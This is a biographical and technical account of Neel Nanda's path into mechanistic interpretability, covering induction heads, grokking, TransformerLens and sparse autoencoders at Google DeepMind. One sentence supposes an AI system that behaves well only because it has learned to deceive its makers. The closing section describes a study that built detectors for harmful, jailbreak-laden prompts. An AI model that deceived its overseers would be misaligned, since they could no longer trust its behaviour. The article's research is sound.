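# Neel Nanda: from Cambridge mathematics to leading Google DeepMind's interpretability team

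## From Cambridge mathematics to AI safety, up to 2021

Neel Nanda is an AI safety researcher who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. *Neel Nanda*, his mentor profile at MATS, a full-time research programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, lists him as a Staff Research Scientist based in London. The profile is for the Winter 2027 cohort, so it describes the post he holds in December 2026. His team tries to find out how existing AI systems work. On the *About Me* page of his website, Nanda says the main goal is to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He has neither a doctorate nor a master's degree, and when he finished his first degree in 2020 he was on course for a career in finance.

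### Neural networks and the attempt to read them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input, such as a sentence, goes in as a list of numbers. The first layer of the network multiplies those numbers by some of its parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule, such as turning every negative result into zero. The next layer does much the same with the first layer's output, and so on until the last layer gives an answer. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way. They change with the input, while the parameters of a finished network stay the same.

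Engineers set the parameters through training rather than by hand. They start from random values, run the network on examples, measure how wrong the answers are, and nudge every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are text and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one.

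Today's language models are transformers, networks that treat a text as a row of positions, one for each token. Much of the computation happens at each position separately, and attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. Nanda explained in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, that each position produces a query (the kind of information to look for), a key (the kind of information it holds) and a value (the information itself). The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions and brings over the values, mostly from the positions that match best. In "Maria put the cup down because she was tired", for example, one of a large model's thousands of heads might carry information about Maria to the position of "she".

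The people who run a network can print out every parameter and activation, but the printout explains very little. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion unlabeled parameters. Training also doesn't favor a tidy design, since any arrangement of numbers that predicts well will do. An interview with Nanda that Wiblin, of the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recorded in 2025 compares this with evolution, which didn't select for living things that were easy to understand. Biologists have still learned a great deal about them, and the interview calls mechanistic interpretability an attempt at "the biology of AI".

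Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a trained network's internals what algorithms it has learned. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Nanda compared it to taking a compiled program, the form that a machine runs, and recovering the source code that a programmer wrote. The comparison is a little generous to the field, because a network never had source code and there may be nothing neat to recover. Nanda acknowledged this to The Inside View, calling the field's starting point a "bold hypothesis". The hypothesis is that some algorithms are natural to express in a network's particular architecture, that training tends to find them, and that people can understand them. He added that researchers can very easily fool themselves into thinking they have found such an algorithm.

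The link to safety is fairly direct. An AI system may behave well because it has the aims its makers wanted, or because it has learned to deceive them or to exploit a flaw in its training. Nanda told AXRP that telling these cases apart could be hard. A researcher who understood the system's internal computation would have evidence besides its behaviour. The field later divided over how complete that understanding has to be. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the historical agenda at the AI company Anthropic as a long-term effort to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into interpretable components and describing how they interact.

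Chris Olah, who later built that team at Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and led the field when it was tiny. The host of The Inside View said it had five people in those days. Nanda did not dispute the number, and estimated that the field had grown to 30 to 50 people by 2023. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that his early success was mostly luck, because someone who joins a small, fast-growing field can quickly become one of its most experienced people for reasons that have little to do with ability.

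### Fan fiction, Cambridge and finance

Nanda came across the arguments for AI safety as a schoolboy. Around 2013, at about 14, he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, online fan fiction in which Harry investigates magic scientifically. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was also among the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The story led Nanda to LessWrong, the main forum of the rationality community, whose members try to reason more accurately, and to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited time and money. He thought the AI arguments made sense but, he told 80,000 Hours, did "absolutely nothing about this for a very long time".

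Part of the reason was that he could not see what there was to do. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, seemed to him an abstract worry for the next century, and he thought researchers did little about it except prove useless theorems. His example is logical induction, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He did not understand how it would help with AI, and in 2025 he said he still didn't.

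He studied pure mathematics at Cambridge and graduated in 2020. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for the 2017 International Mathematical Olympiad lists a Neel Nanda who won a gold medal for the United Kingdom and ranked 36th. The name and date fit, so this is very probably the same person. Much of the surviving material from his student years is for teaching. He wrote notes that concentrated on intuition for most second-year courses and a handful of third-year ones, including measure theory, algebraic number theory and formal logic. He recorded ten hours of revision lectures on linear algebra, complex analysis and the course on groups, rings and modules, and collected almost a thousand student reviews of Cambridge mathematics courses. He also wrote lesson plans for four workshops on planning, habits, disagreement and building systems, adapted from classes at the Center for Applied Rationality.

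Nanda started his blog from a similar impulse, to cure himself of perfectionism, and published each post as a rough first draft. According to Wiblin, it began as a challenge to write one post a day for a month. Wiblin also credits those posts with helping to seed the field of mechanistic interpretability. That seems generous, since *About Me* says many of the blog's posts are about self-improvement and rationality. Nanda's habit of explaining things in public, quickly and without polish, carried over into his later work.

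In the summers he interned at Jane Street and Jump Trading, two firms that hire mathematicians to trade on financial markets. He said in interviews that he enjoyed the work, though he writes in *About Me* that finance "wasn't for me". He told 80,000 Hours that quantitative finance is "kind of great", and recommended it to anyone who does not care about AI safety.

### The decision of 2020

By the end of his degree, Nanda had an offer from Jane Street. He had planned to do a master's in mathematics, which 80,000 Hours describes as the default for people doing well at his university, but the pandemic made another year of study look doubtful. That left the job in finance, which he nearly took.

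One influence was an advising call with 80,000 Hours. The organisation writes that the call got him thinking about AI safety more concretely and made it feel like a real option. It has an obvious interest in crediting its own advice, and Nanda's account is less flattering. He came off the call annoyed because the advisers "just kept telling me to do AI safety". But he agrees that their introductions to established researchers were what mattered. He found that these were sane people in respectable jobs whose research he could follow. Some of them argued that GPT-3 had changed what was possible, because researchers could now run interesting experiments on a capable language model. This was new to Nanda, who had pictured the field as theorems about logical induction.

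He also questioned his reluctance to work on alignment. He told The Inside View that when he asked himself why he didn't really want to, he found only a vague sense that the subject was messy. He had no idea what the work involved and had never checked. He thought this was a bad reason to rule out a problem he had believed in, at least in theory, for years.

Nanda could try safety research for a year before deciding whether to make it his career, and stop if the year went badly. This reasoning assumes that he could still get a job in finance afterwards, which was reasonable for a Cambridge mathematician with two finance internships. If so, he would lose about a year if he guessed wrong, whereas taking the Jane Street job at once would have left his main question unanswered. He has since said that the decision was much easier than he thought at the time, though he grants that it was far less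 clear in 2020 than it later became that the risks were real or that there was useful experimental work to do.

### Three internships

Nanda spent the year after graduating on three consecutive internships. 80,000 Hours helped him find the first, at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity. He describes the work as "mathsy theory stuff". It almost certainly led to *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the earliest entry in *Nanda, Neel*, ML Anthology's list of his publications. The paper addresses that kind of problem, its first author, Michael Cohen, was at the institute, and it first appeared in February 2021, in the middle of Nanda's internship year. The final version, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2022, gives Nanda's affiliation as Google DeepMind. This probably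 reflects the job he took later rather than his second internship, which was on a different subject.

The paper is about how a program can learn to imitate a person, called the demonstrator, when mistakes are permanent. Earlier theory had assumed that the world restarts, as if a driver got a new car after every crash, but here it never does. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight. It updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act, and at each step it considers only the models that rank high enough, by a cutoff α. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and the imitator lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives two actions 70 and 30 per cent, and another gives them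 50 and 50. The minimums are 50 and 30, so the imitator asks for help 20 per cent of the time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop completely. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is finite and at most |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays under consideration, and in that case the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's. The result most clearly relevant to safety limits the risk of disasters. If an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, the chance that it happens under the imitator while the true model is still under consideration is also small, and the paper gives an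 upper bound. This holds provided the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The guarantees require the imitator's list to contain an exact model of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. Setting α also requires an estimate of w, and they can offer no general guidance on how to make one. With α set properly, the bound on how much the imitator asks grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w, so it could ask a vast number of questions if the true model looked improbable at the start. They call this dependence a weakness of their approach.

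Nanda's second internship was at DeepMind, where he worked on fairness and robustness, roughly whether a system treats different groups evenly and whether it keeps working on unfamiliar inputs. His third was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, where he did some interpretability work. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, who was then a doctoral student there, has said that one of Nanda's internships was with him, presumably this one. Neither internship seems to have produced a paper, since the next entries in ML Anthology's list date from 2023.

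"Nothing I did really clicked," Nanda told The Inside View. He said that all three internships were "a bit of a mess" for various reasons, that he did not take to the research areas, and that much of the year fell during the pandemic. Some of his later opinions suggest another reason the Oxford work did not appeal to him. By 2023 he was complaining about people who come to alignment through theory, build elegant hypotheses and never check them against real language models. The Oxford theorem needs a perfect model of the demonstrator, which puts it a long way from any real system. The Berkeley internship is harder to explain this way, because it was already in interpretability.

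Nanda had set out to check whether the problem was real and whether he could do something useful about it. After spending much of the year around alignment researchers, he was convinced of both. He had been sceptical of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. According to 80,000 Hours, he decided that he did not need it, because the danger was pressing enough that reducing it would be a good way to save lives today. When Chris Olah offered him a job at Anthropic, he still had no line of research he wanted to pursue, and he doubted that he could spend every day on work he did not enjoy, however much good it did.

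## Anthropic and independent research, 2021 to early 2023

Nanda accepted Olah's offer, though he had expected mechanistic interpretability to be narrow and tedious. He told The Inside View that his reasoning "wasn't great" but that he "made the correct decision." He said he had badly underrated the chance to be personally mentored by the founder of a field.

Nanda's website lists his jobs in order but gives no dates and no reason for leaving Anthropic. He probably started in the middle or second half of 2021, after his year of internships, and left during 2022. The team was tiny. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) traces its ideas to a year of conversations between Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Nanda and Olah, which suggests a core group of about four. It credits Olah with the foundations and Nanda with greatly improving the group's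 thinking about how attention heads work together.

### Two attention heads and a repeated name

GPT-3 was too complicated for Elhage and colleagues to start with. It has 96 layers and alternates attention with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each position separately. So they studied models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers.

In a transformer, each position in the text has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token at that position. Every attention head reads from the stream and adds its output back to it, so later heads can use the output of earlier ones.

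If a text has mentioned "Neel Nanda" and reaches "Neel" again, "Nanda" is a very good guess for the next token, though it rarely follows "Neel" in ordinary text. Assuming each name is one token, two heads in successive layers can produce this prediction. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information forward by one position, so the stream at "Nanda" includes a record that the token before it was "Neel". In the second layer, an induction head operates at the latest "Neel", where its query matches any position just after a "Neel". The key at "Nanda" contains that record, so the head takes its value from "Nanda" and makes "Nanda" more likely as the next token.

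A one-layer model can't do this because its key at "Nanda" depends only on that position, not on the token next to it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer ones.

When one head uses the output of an earlier one, the two compose. This can happen in three ways, and Nanda says he came up with their names. The example shows key composition, because the previous-token head changes the key at "Nanda". In query composition, the earlier head changes the later head's query. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this in GPT-2. There, an earlier head finds the first "Neel" and copies its position, say 40, to the second "Neel". The induction head's query then picks out position 41, where "Nanda" is. In value composition, the earlier head changes the information that the later head copies. This would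 happen if the induction head copied the record of "Neel" that an earlier head had placed at the "Nanda" position, rather than "Nanda" itself.

To test their account, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing English doesn't help predict such a string, but the induction heads still found the token that had come next in the earlier repetition. The original paper also reported that the only significant composition in this model ran through one previous-token head. Olah later corrected this result, which was partly due to a software bug. The previous-token head is still as important as reported, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the two-head account is a simplification even for this toy model.

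The paper has a much larger gap, which Elhage and colleagues call a major weakness. It explains little about MLP layers, which hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Nanda told AXRP that it was "far and away the coolest paper" he had been involved in, but that some of its techniques had not proved very useful. One involves writing out every path information can take through a network, and the number of paths soon becomes unmanageable.

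Olah returned to the framework in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). In 2021 the team had no way to separate a network's features, the properties of the input that it represents internally, because networks pack many of them into the same activations. As a proxy, they checked whether certain products of the network's weight matrices had positive eigenvalues. For a head that copies, positive eigenvalues mean roughly that the tokens it reads become more likely in the output. Olah now describes the heads in terms of features. A previous-token head turns a feature X into "the previous token was X". When the current token is X, an induction head attends to positions with that feature and turns whatever is there into an instruction to output it. This account explains why the eigenvalue test worked without changing the mechanism, and it is more general because X need not be a particular word.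 Olah's note reports no new experiments, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the whole update like informal remarks at a lab meeting.

### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are behind most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting the later tokens of a text better than the earlier ones, and measured it by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. They defined an induction head solely by its behaviour on repeated random text, where it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token.

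They followed 34 models through training, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and about 13 billion parameters. The models with more than one layer all changed abruptly early on, mostly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of text. In this window, induction heads formed and the models gained over three-quarters of their eventual in-context learning. The models also began to make a new kind of mistake. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". After the change, the models were worse at predicting "Potter", as expected if they were now continuing the earlier pattern.

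The timing could still be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues intervened. They altered the transformer so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position, which gives a single layer information that normally takes two layers to obtain. One-layer models, which otherwise show barely any in-context learning, then developed it, and deeper models developed it sooner. They also switched off attention heads one at a time in small trained models. In the models with only attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

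The case for large models is much weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not switch off heads in their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. Other kinds of composition might also form in the same window and contribute more to in-context learning. In their largest model, they found heads that meet the strict definition and also do something more abstract. One of them, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attends to the word that should come next in the translation. But a few examples cannot show how much such heads contribute overall. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP layers, and medium and correlational for large models. The last rating looks generous, since it rests mainly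 on timing and on extrapolation from small models. Nanda later found induction heads in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, but this shows only that they exist there, not how much they contribute to in-context learning.

The paper lists Nanda among its core research contributors, though he told AXRP that he was less involved in it than in the framework. He also worried that interpretability could make AI more dangerous by helping companies build more capable models, and called this by far his strongest guess about how his work might turn out to be bad for the world. A paper proposing a rival to the transformer had compared its design with induction heads, and he thought induction heads might have inspired the design. He was less worried about research on small models, which he did next.

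### Grokking and addition on a circle

Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2022 that a small network can memorise its training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get them right. They called this grokking, and nobody had a settled explanation for it. Nanda thought it was an obvious target for mechanistic interpretability, and he worked on it as an independent researcher after leaving Anthropic.

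Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network had one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 6 comes after 5. It soon got every training pair right, but did badly on the test pairs until it had gone through the training data around 10,000 times.

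Nanda worked out from the trained network's parameters how it was adding. Its method was similar to adding hours on a 12-hour clock. Nine o'clock is 270° round the dial, and adding five hours turns the hour hand another 150°. The total is 420°, or one full turn plus 60°, so the hand points to 2 o'clock.

The network puts its 113 numbers around a circle. It represents the number a by the sine and cosine of an angle wa, where w is 360° × k/113 and k is a whole number. To add two angles when it has only their sines and cosines, it uses a standard identity:

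cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For 9 and 5 on the clock, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. A matching identity gives the sine. The attention and MLP layers do these calculations. The output layer then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. On the clock, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

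With 113 numbers on one circle, the runner-up would score about 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer next to the right one on one circle is generally further away on others, so the right answer has a clearly higher total. Nanda told The Inside View that he had not expected a network to add like this.

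A researcher looking for waves in a network might find some that don't affect its output, so Nanda and colleagues checked their account in several ways. The activations and parameters showed regular waves throughout. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency (one value of k). A weighted sum of the five predicted cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores.

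The best evidence came from removing parts of the network's computation. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the network did much worse. When they removed everything except the five, its error fell by 70 per cent, though from an already tiny level. They also removed from the MLP activations the ten directions that hold the five sines and five cosines. This raised the error from near zero to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 a network would score by giving all 113 answers the same probability. These results would be hard to explain if the network were adding in some other way.

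Once they knew the algorithm, they could watch it form. One measure, restricted loss, is the network's error when it keeps only the five key frequencies. Another, excluded loss, is its error on the training pairs without them, which shows how much it still relies on memory. These divide the training into three phases:

- **Memorisation**, up to about 1,400 passes through the data. The network learns the training pairs by heart and makes no use of the five frequencies.
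- **Circuit formation**, from 1,400 to 9,400 passes. The rotation method gradually takes over on the training pairs. The test results stay poor, because the memorised part still pushes the network towards wrong answers on pairs it has not seen.
- **Cleanup**, from 9,400 to 14,000 passes. The network sheds what it memorised, and the test results suddenly improve.

The shedding comes from weight decay, a standard training rule that keeps shrinking parameters towards zero. The rotation method needs smaller parameters than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok. The sudden jump therefore came at the end of a process that had taken thousands of passes.

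This matters for safety because dangerous abilities might also seem to appear suddenly, and a measure of hidden progress could give a warning. The paper's two measures cannot yet do this because they depend on the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew only from studying the finished network. They acknowledge that they cannot predict when a jump will come, and that the analysis took much manual work on one small task.

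For Nanda, it was the first research that felt like his own. At Anthropic, he had worried that he was only helping with other people's projects. He found the algorithm, both progress measures and the three phases, though Tom Lieberum had built the basic set-up and noticed the periodic patterns, and Jacob Steinhardt suggested presenting the results as progress measures. "This is my research thing that I owned," Nanda told The Inside View, adding that this was probably when he most clearly wanted to stay in the field. In the paper, he thanks Olah and the Anthropic team and says the work would never have happened without their mentorship.

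Later researchers have largely accepted the account of this network. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) builds on it, with one circuit that memorises and another that generalises. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) finds the same kind of waves in networks that add more than two numbers, though grokking weakens as the count rises. But networks can also learn other methods. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues named this network's method the "clock" algorithm and showed that others include one they called "pizza", and that networks can run several in parallel.

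It is less clear how far the result extends beyond addition. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that this use of waves is specific to modular addition, and looks for a version that covers other mathematical operations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how untidy the findings had become. Networks with one MLP layer and no attention used about half as many frequencies as there were numbers. That would be about 56 for Nanda's task, but his network used five. The paper argues that the different versions share one abstract algorithm. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tests whether a network with built-in geometric constraints can skip the memorisation phase.

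### Tools and teaching

This kind of research requires seeing and changing the numbers inside a model. At Anthropic, Elhage had built a tool for that called Garcon, which the company described publicly but seems not to have released. As an independent researcher, Nanda wrote his own library, TransformerLens. It can store every activation, and change any of them, while an open model such as GPT-2 processes a text.

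Activation patching shows why that is useful. A researcher runs a model on a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is and stores the activations. They then run it on the same sentence with the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower, swap in one activation from the first run, and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. Most swaps make no difference, but the few that change the answer show where the model holds the information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

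Nanda was also annoyed at how much he'd had to learn for himself, and set out to make it easier for others. His glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer*, was meant to cover every concept he thought people should know, and grew to 33,000 words. In a series of posts, "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", he explained what he saw as the main areas of the field and how he would approach them, and tried to rank the problems by difficulty so that newcomers could choose one. On AXRP he said, for example, that he would love someone to write simple tests for the common types of attention head, run them on a range of open models, and put the results for every head in a wiki.

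He began his video walkthroughs one night in a call booth at a Californian co-working space. He talked through the framework paper for three hours, until 3 a.m., drawing diagrams on his laptop's trackpad. He remembers the video getting about 5,000 views, a large audience for such a small field. Several people told him the paper had made no sense to them until they watched it, though this is only anecdotal evidence that the teaching worked.

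## Joining Google DeepMind and leading its interpretability team, 2023 to early 2025

Nanda joined Google DeepMind in 2023 as an individual researcher. A few months later the head of the interpretability team unexpectedly stepped down, and Nanda gradually took over. According to Wiblin, Nanda had no management experience. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he ended up running the team "by accident" and did not know whether he would be good at it. As with his trial year in safety research, failure would have done little harm, since he could have stepped down and someone else would have taken the job.

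Nanda turned out to enjoy managing, which he says many researchers do only grudgingly. By July 2025 the team had about eight people. His manager is Rohin Shah, whom he credits with steering the company in safer directions, largely by being a technical adviser whom decision makers trust.

### Multiple choice in a large model

The methods from Nanda's earlier work had succeeded mostly on tiny networks. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested them on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Circuit analysis means finding the parts of a network that produce one behaviour and working out what each part does. Tom Lieberum, who had also worked on grokking, led the project. János Kramár rebuilt the code to handle large models, and Nanda gave high-level advice and commented on drafts.

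The task was to answer exam questions with four options, labelled A to D. A model has to identify the right answer and then find its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 26 per cent of the letters right, about what guessing would get, while the full model got 68 per cent.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, which makes 5,200 components. Of these, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter. When the researchers used activation patching to copy the outputs of those 45 from one question to another, Chinchilla mostly answered the second question with the first question's letter.

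The most interesting of the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right option and copy it. They seem to rely only partly on the option's position in the list, which wouldn't depend on the labels themselves. When the researchers replaced A to D with random capital letters, a simplified version of the heads based on position recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though Chinchilla was bad at those questions anyway.

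The methods for finding the important components scaled, at least for the last stage of one narrow task. Working out what information those components used was much harder. Lieberum and colleagues called their results noisy and at times contradictory, and the work took a lot of manual labour.

### The bet on sparse autoencoders

The team's next big project was a way to find out automatically what a model's activations represent. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so looking at one neuron at a time often doesn't reveal this. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations and uses many more directions than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

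A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to unpack them. It takes a list x of n activations and computes two things:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns x into a much longer list f(x), using ReLU to replace every negative number with zero. The second line, the decoder, has one direction for each entry of f(x). It multiplies each direction by its entry and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training sets the weights W and the offsets b. Researchers call the entries latents rather than features because they may not match anything the model uses. Training doesn't specify what each latent should represent, so afterwards a person or a language model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and guesses what it means.

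Training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f(x))

The first term measures how badly x̂ approximates x. The second pushes most latents to zero, so that each activation breaks down into a few pieces that a person can inspect. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse approximation.

The second term also has an unwanted effect called shrinkage. Suppose that x contains a single feature of strength 1 and that λ is 1. If the latent has the correct value, 1, the error is 0 and the penalty is 1, for a loss of 1. If the latent is only 0.5, the error is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.5, for a loss of 0.75. The loss is lower in the second case, so training pushes the latent below its correct value.

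*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) fixed this by giving the encoder two parts. One determines which latents are active and the other estimates their strength, and the penalty applies only to the first. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for a similarly accurate approximation. To make the comparison fair, the ordinary SAEs had 50 per cent more latents, which offset the extra compute needed to train the Gated version. In a small blind study, people found the two kinds of latent about equally easy to interpret.

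Three months later, in *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) improved on this with a simpler design. An encoder often gives a small positive number when a feature is absent, and ReLU keeps these false positives. Their replacement, JumpReLU, has a separate threshold for each latent. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. They also changed the penalty to λ times the number of active latents, which removes the incentive to shrink their values.

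A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves that number the same, so there is no signal for which way to move the threshold during training. But the average over many inputs does change smoothly, and the researchers estimated its slope from the inputs very close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, JumpReLU SAEs approximated the activations better than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity. They also matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs, which keep only the K strongest latents.

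### Gemma Scope

Training SAEs for a modern model is expensive, which had kept most researchers outside the big companies from using them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released *Gemma Scope* (2024), a free set of SAEs for every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. Making the SAEs took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk.

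The aim was to let outsiders do more ambitious safety research, such as tracing whole circuits through a model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes a successor that Google has since released for its Gemma 3 models.

Gemma Scope also gives a good picture of who did what on the team:

- **Tom Lieberum** led the evaluations and the writing, and designed the training code with Vikrant Varma.
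- **Senthooran Rajamanoharan** developed JumpReLU and led the training of the SAEs.
- **Arthur Conmy** led the public release and trained some of the additional SAEs.
- **János Kramár** wrote much of the underlying interpretability code.
- **Lewis Smith** wrote the tutorial and helped with the training code and the release.
- **Rohin Shah** and **Anca Dragan** provided leadership and advice, as did Nanda.

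Nanda also coordinated the launch and wrote the paper's list of open problems. One was "Do SAEs really find the 'true' concepts in a model?" Another group of problems concerned whether SAEs could beat simpler methods in fair comparisons on real tasks. At the time, researchers did not agree on how to measure an SAE's quality.

### Evidence against the bet

Over the next year Nanda helped to produce much of the evidence that the bet was not succeeding. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues including Nanda, tested the hope that SAEs would find one complete set of basic features. The researchers moved latents from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some of them improved the approximation, which showed that the smaller SAE was incomplete. The researchers also trained another SAE on the directions that a large SAE had learned. It split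 many of them into simpler parts, which showed that those latents were not basic. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

*SAEBench* (2025), by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, again including Nanda, scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. SAEs that did better on the standard trade-off between accuracy and sparsity did not reliably do better on practical tasks. This weakened the case for the Gated and JumpReLU designs, whose main advantage was on that trade-off.

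*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with linear probes, which need much less compute. To build a probe, a researcher collects examples that do and don't have some property, such as being in French, and records the model's activations on each. Training then finds one weight per activation, so that the weighted sum is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. A probe can only detect the property its examples define, whereas an SAE might reveal something that nobody thought to look for. But a probe is quick to train and takes almost no compute to run.

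Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs in conditions where they thought SAEs might have an advantage: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. The SAEs did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The researchers had published a more favourable preliminary account, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they called the new results "substantially more negative".

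### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025 the team published its own test of SAEs in a post titled "Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with hard safety problems one day, they should already do something that simpler methods could not. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful user requests.

They used 4,046 training prompts, a mixture of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks, text designed to get a model to comply, to some of the harmful requests. They also put harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words, so that a detector could not rely on alarming vocabulary. The hardest test had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that had not appeared in training. The team expected a detector based on a few SAE latents to do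 well here, because it would have to rely on the main concepts. They thought an ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation, was more likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts.

The opposite happened. On the new prompts, the linear probe scored over 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A single latent could not separate even the training prompts well. With about 20 latents, the detector was almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little chat, but further training on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

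SAEs did help clean the data. One latent that separated the two classes very well seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws in other datasets by looking at the texts that most activated a linear probe.

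Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not really test SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a detector limited to a few of those concepts might not do better on new data. The team had partly conceded this, writing that it was no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should win. But the objection does not apply to one of its results. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's full approximation x̂, with no limit on the number of latents, scored up to 0.048 lower on the new prompts than a probe trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost information that mattered for the task, which a perfect SAE would not do.

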